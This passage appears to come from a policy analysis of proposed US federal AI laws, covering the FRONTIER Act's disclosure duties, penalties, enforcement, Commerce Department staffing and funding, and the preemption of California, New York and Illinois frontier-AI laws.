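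Congress should also record why each disclosure is necessary. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit accepted Oregon's interest in fairer bargaining over drug prices, but noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough. A finding that hospitals need error rates to choose a diagnostic model would support the law better than a general statement in favor of transparency. Sponsors should avoid suggesting that they want to change a model's political views, because a court might take that as evidence of the law's purpose.

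The government could publish the documents itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much money reached charities, but said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial forms. The FRONTIER Act would instead have developers publish critical audits. Having the Under Secretary post them, with space for the company's reply, would lower the constitutional risk. It would also stop companies from removing old versions of their frameworks.

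Finally, each duty should be in its own subsection, with a clause that keeps the others in force if a court strikes one down. The trial judge in *Stolfi* struck down Oregon's entire reporting requirement after analyzing only the part about reasons for price increases, and the Ninth Circuit noted that courts should normally remove only the invalid part. With separate subsections, a developer that defeated the duty to justify changes to its framework would still have to publish its test scores.

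## Enforcement and the fate of state rules

The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in would enforce the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties. Under section 4 of the text the US House received in July, either could ask a court to order compliance and impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Section 5 sets the same maximum for most violations of the IVO rules.

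A fixed maximum penalty is light for large developers and very heavy for small ones. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might choose to pay the penalty for a few weeks rather than publish a damaging test result just before a launch. For a company barely above the bill's threshold of $50 million over three years, the same penalty would be about 22 times its daily revenue. The EU's AI Act addresses this by capping fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

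The Future of Privacy Forum thought the June draft, which had the same daily limit, might be less strict than the state laws. California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, and none of them clearly limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The comparison depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a transparency report were 30 days late, the federal maximum would be $30 million, but a California court that treated the late report as one violation could impose only $1 million.

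### Who could go to court

State enforcement is partly a safeguard in case the Justice Department does not act. The June draft also shared enforcement with the states, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that this way the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

The July bill weakens that insurance. A state attorney general would normally have to notify federal officials before suing, and the US Attorney General could join the case. If the US Attorney General sued first, states could not sue the same company over the same violation while that case was pending. If the state sued first, a federal case would pause the state's case, which would resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient US Attorney General could therefore sue a company, agree to a small penalty in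 a binding judgment, and probably end the state's case. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state object before a judge approved the settlement.

Researchers would have no right to sue a developer. If a company left its test results out of a transparency report, a university team could only complain to officials. Courts would rarely intervene if the officials did nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law.

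Trahan's office compares the June draft's shared enforcement to the federal children's privacy law and the Clean Air Act. The Clean Air Act goes further than the draft, since it also lets ordinary people sue polluters. Congress could give researchers a much narrower right to ask a court to make a company publish a missing document, with no damages. Few people would bring speculative suits without the prospect of damages, and judges wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe.

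Bullock (2026) pointed out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft would penalize a developer for not hiring an auditor, but left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate. The July bill has much the same problem. A developer would have to tell its IVO how it planned to respond to recommendations, but section 5 doesn't expressly require it to follow them.

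If the danger became imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and up to ten years in prison for willful violations. Section 8 would make such an order the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The government has already acted without such a procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public entirely. Under section 8, the Secretary would have to publish each final order and the reasons for it, with redactions. Researchers could then examine the government's case for calling a model dangerous. They might not see a provisional order, which could last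 up to 45 days, because the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### Whether Commerce could do the work

The July bill gives the work of reading reports and judging redactions to the new Under Secretary, but authorizes no money for the office apart from fees that cover the developer register. CAISI is the nearest thing Commerce has to an existing staff for the job, and its budget is small:

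| Source | Amount for CAISI |
|---|---|
| House members' letter of April 2026 | $10 million allocated |
| NIST presentation of June 2026 | $11 million now, $28 million in the 2027 request |
| Trahan's office, June 2026 | $15 million now, $100 million a year under the June draft |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted the April letter, and NIST (2026) gave the June figures to its advisory committee. The think tank IFP also uses the $15 million figure and considers it too little for CAISI's existing work. The estimates may cover different funds. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Obernolte at a January hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

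A small staff could read the documents. If the law covered 12 large developers, five of them very large, they might send or publish 12 frameworks, 12 compliance audits, 48 summaries of internal risk, 60 transparency reports, 10 IVO reports, 10 responses to those reports and 100 incident reports in a year. If each of these 252 documents took one person a week, reading them all would take about six people. Judging 400 disputed redactions a year would take about one more person.

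Checking whether the documents are true would take longer than reading them. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time. Doing a similar study at all 12 companies twice a year would take about 15 people. Including the people who read the documents, the total would be 22, or $5.5 million a year if each costs $250,000 including overheads. That is half of CAISI's budget on NIST's figure, and it excludes lawyers, secure storage and the computing power to rerun tests. Commerce could therefore read the documents now, but could check the claims in them only by giving up much of CAISI's current work. With $28 million it could probably do both.

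Finding qualified people may be harder than paying for them. An official who judges a redaction has to know whether competitors already use the training method it hides, and most people with that knowledge work for those competitors. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the July bill has no such provision. The office would also have only 180 days to write its main rules.

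Congress could fund the office by widening the registration fee. Raising $20 million a year from 12 developers would cost each about $1.7 million, a small amount for companies that have each spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

Funding would not guarantee interest in the work. In July, Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought it worth building the office early, because the government can't assemble this expertise in a few months after something goes wrong.

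### Preemption in the federal drafts

The sponsors have changed their minds about state law twice since June.

| Federal text | State laws it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting | No end date |
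| FRONTIER Act as revised (summary) | No stronger state rules | Not applicable |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | No stronger state rules | Not applicable |

Trahan's office described the June freeze as fairly limited. It would have displaced California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a law on watermarking AI-generated content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", although Mollenkamp noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing laws and preempting them.

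Bullock expected courts to read the freeze more broadly, by considering a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, Bullock thought the June draft would displace parts of Texas and Colorado law and perhaps some state rules on children's chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

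Section 9 of the July bill covers fewer subjects. It would probably not displace AB 2013, because summaries of training data are not usually about catastrophic risk. It also expressly lets states keep generally applicable laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. But it would permanently displace the state rules that fall within its scope.

Section 9 also protects many more companies than the bill regulates. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties, yet no state could make it disclose its tests for catastrophic risk. The part on incident reporting extends beyond catastrophic risk to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state law requiring developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged an adult's suicide might therefore be preempted, even though no federal rule would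 require those reports.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. Section 9 bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which could mean duties created after the Act or any duties beyond the federal ones. California's SB 53 would survive under the first reading, but parts of it might not under the second.

This ambiguity is more serious because Section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and possibly 21 months to hire an IVO. The auditing institute AVERI asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready, according to Lori Trahan's office. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in June of the same gap between state and federal rules. Congress could avoid it by starting preemption on each subject only when companies must comply with the matching federal rule.

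The November proposals avoid these problems by leaving stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release. Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy, also wants room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so this isn't only a Democratic position.

### Three state laws under section 9

Suppose a state passed three laws to help independent researchers: a duty for developers to publish bias tests, a safe harbor, and a right of access for universities.

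Section 9 would probably leave the duty to publish bias tests in force. The only disclosure rules it displaces concern catastrophic risk, and the bill's definition of that term does not cover bias. The June draft would have restricted this law much more. It treated evaluating a model before release as part of development, so a state that required bias tests before launch would probably have had to wait three years to enforce the requirement.

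Most of the safe harbor would survive as well. A state can exempt researchers from liability under its own contract and computer-crime laws without requiring developers to disclose or report anything, but it could not block federal claims under the CFAA or section 1201. A rule against suspending researchers' accounts would be more vulnerable because it would impose a duty on developers, who could argue that the duty concerned outside evaluation of catastrophic risk. The state would have a better chance if it protected research on all software, since section 9 spares laws that don't target AI developers.

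Universities' right of access would be weakened most, because section 9 specifically displaces access duties when the purpose is to assess catastrophic risk. The state could probably still require access for other research, such as a study of medical advice in Spanish.

Many projects would be hard to classify. A team searching a model for hidden backdoors can't know whether it will find one that distorts medical advice or one that helps someone attack a power grid. A developer would have reason to call every such request for access catastrophic-risk research and refuse it. The state should therefore put access for each purpose in a separate provision, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others.

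The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would probably leave all three laws in force if the final texts match their sponsors' descriptions.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

Trump has been the most prominent supporter of a single national rule. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Obernolte has long wanted one too. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the July bill, also preferred uniform standards to separate rules in fifty states, according to Obernolte's office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked the bill because it would set one standard for a handful of leading companies and leave everyone else alone.

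The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has displaced state laws on new technologies mainly to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to keep one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise. Congress typically displaced state laws only when it had a federal rule to replace them.

The cost of conflicting rules is so far a weak argument for preempting frontier safety laws, because the three states' transparency duties are nearly identical. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Costs would rise if the states' rules diverged. For example, ten separate state audits at $2 million each would cost a developer $20 million a year. That is about 6 percent of annual AI spending for a company at the bill's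 $1 billion threshold, but 0.6 percent for one at the $10 billion threshold.

The objection that California would be governing Ohio is stronger, since people in Ohio can't vote out California's legislators. But it applies much more to laws that change a product than to laws that require companies to disclose facts about it. If California makes a company publish a test result, researchers in Ohio can read it too, and the model Ohioans use stays the same.

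Federal expertise is the best of the three reasons. Bullock notes that Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework. A federal agency could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks. That is a good argument for federal rules, but Congress could adopt them without removing the state ones.

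The coalition behind ARI's September letter wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told Mollenkamp that preemption would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Bullock takes a middle position, that Congress could replace state rules on a narrow subject if it enacted a strong federal rule on it.

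The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for letting states experiment. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports closely follow California's. The June draft used California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but by July the sponsors had switched to the 72 hours that New York and Illinois use. Illinois had also required independent audits before the July bill did. If Congress had frozen state law in 2025, the bill's drafters would have had much less state law to draw on.

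States can also correct a mistake sooner, because they pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does. Bullock feared that the June draft would lock in rules that were good for 2026 but too weak for later models. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly warned that the draft Anthropic had been circulating could forestall stronger regulation.

For research on trustworthiness, a federal minimum that states can exceed is the better choice. Congress has so far shown little interest in requiring evidence about bias or reliability, so states may be the only ones to require it. Companies could still have much of the consistency they want. SB 53 already lets California accept an incident report filed under an equivalent federal rule, and Congress could set a common reporting form and deadline and still let states ask for more.

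### The executive order and the three state laws

In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

The order has not displaced any of the three frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its law the following spring. In October 2026, AEI still listed all three as enacted. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the choices California still had to make in implementing SB 53. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three laws.

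A lawsuit would not be easy to win, because the task force would need to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The argument that AI development crosses state lines became harder to use after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A First Amendment claim might have a better chance, but xAI has already failed to get an injunction against AB 2013 on that ground.

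Congress has also been unwilling to override state AI laws for the administration. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

The order may still discourage states from passing new laws, though it is hard to count the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. A legislature considering a right of access for researchers would have to plan for lawsuits from both the Justice Department and the industry.
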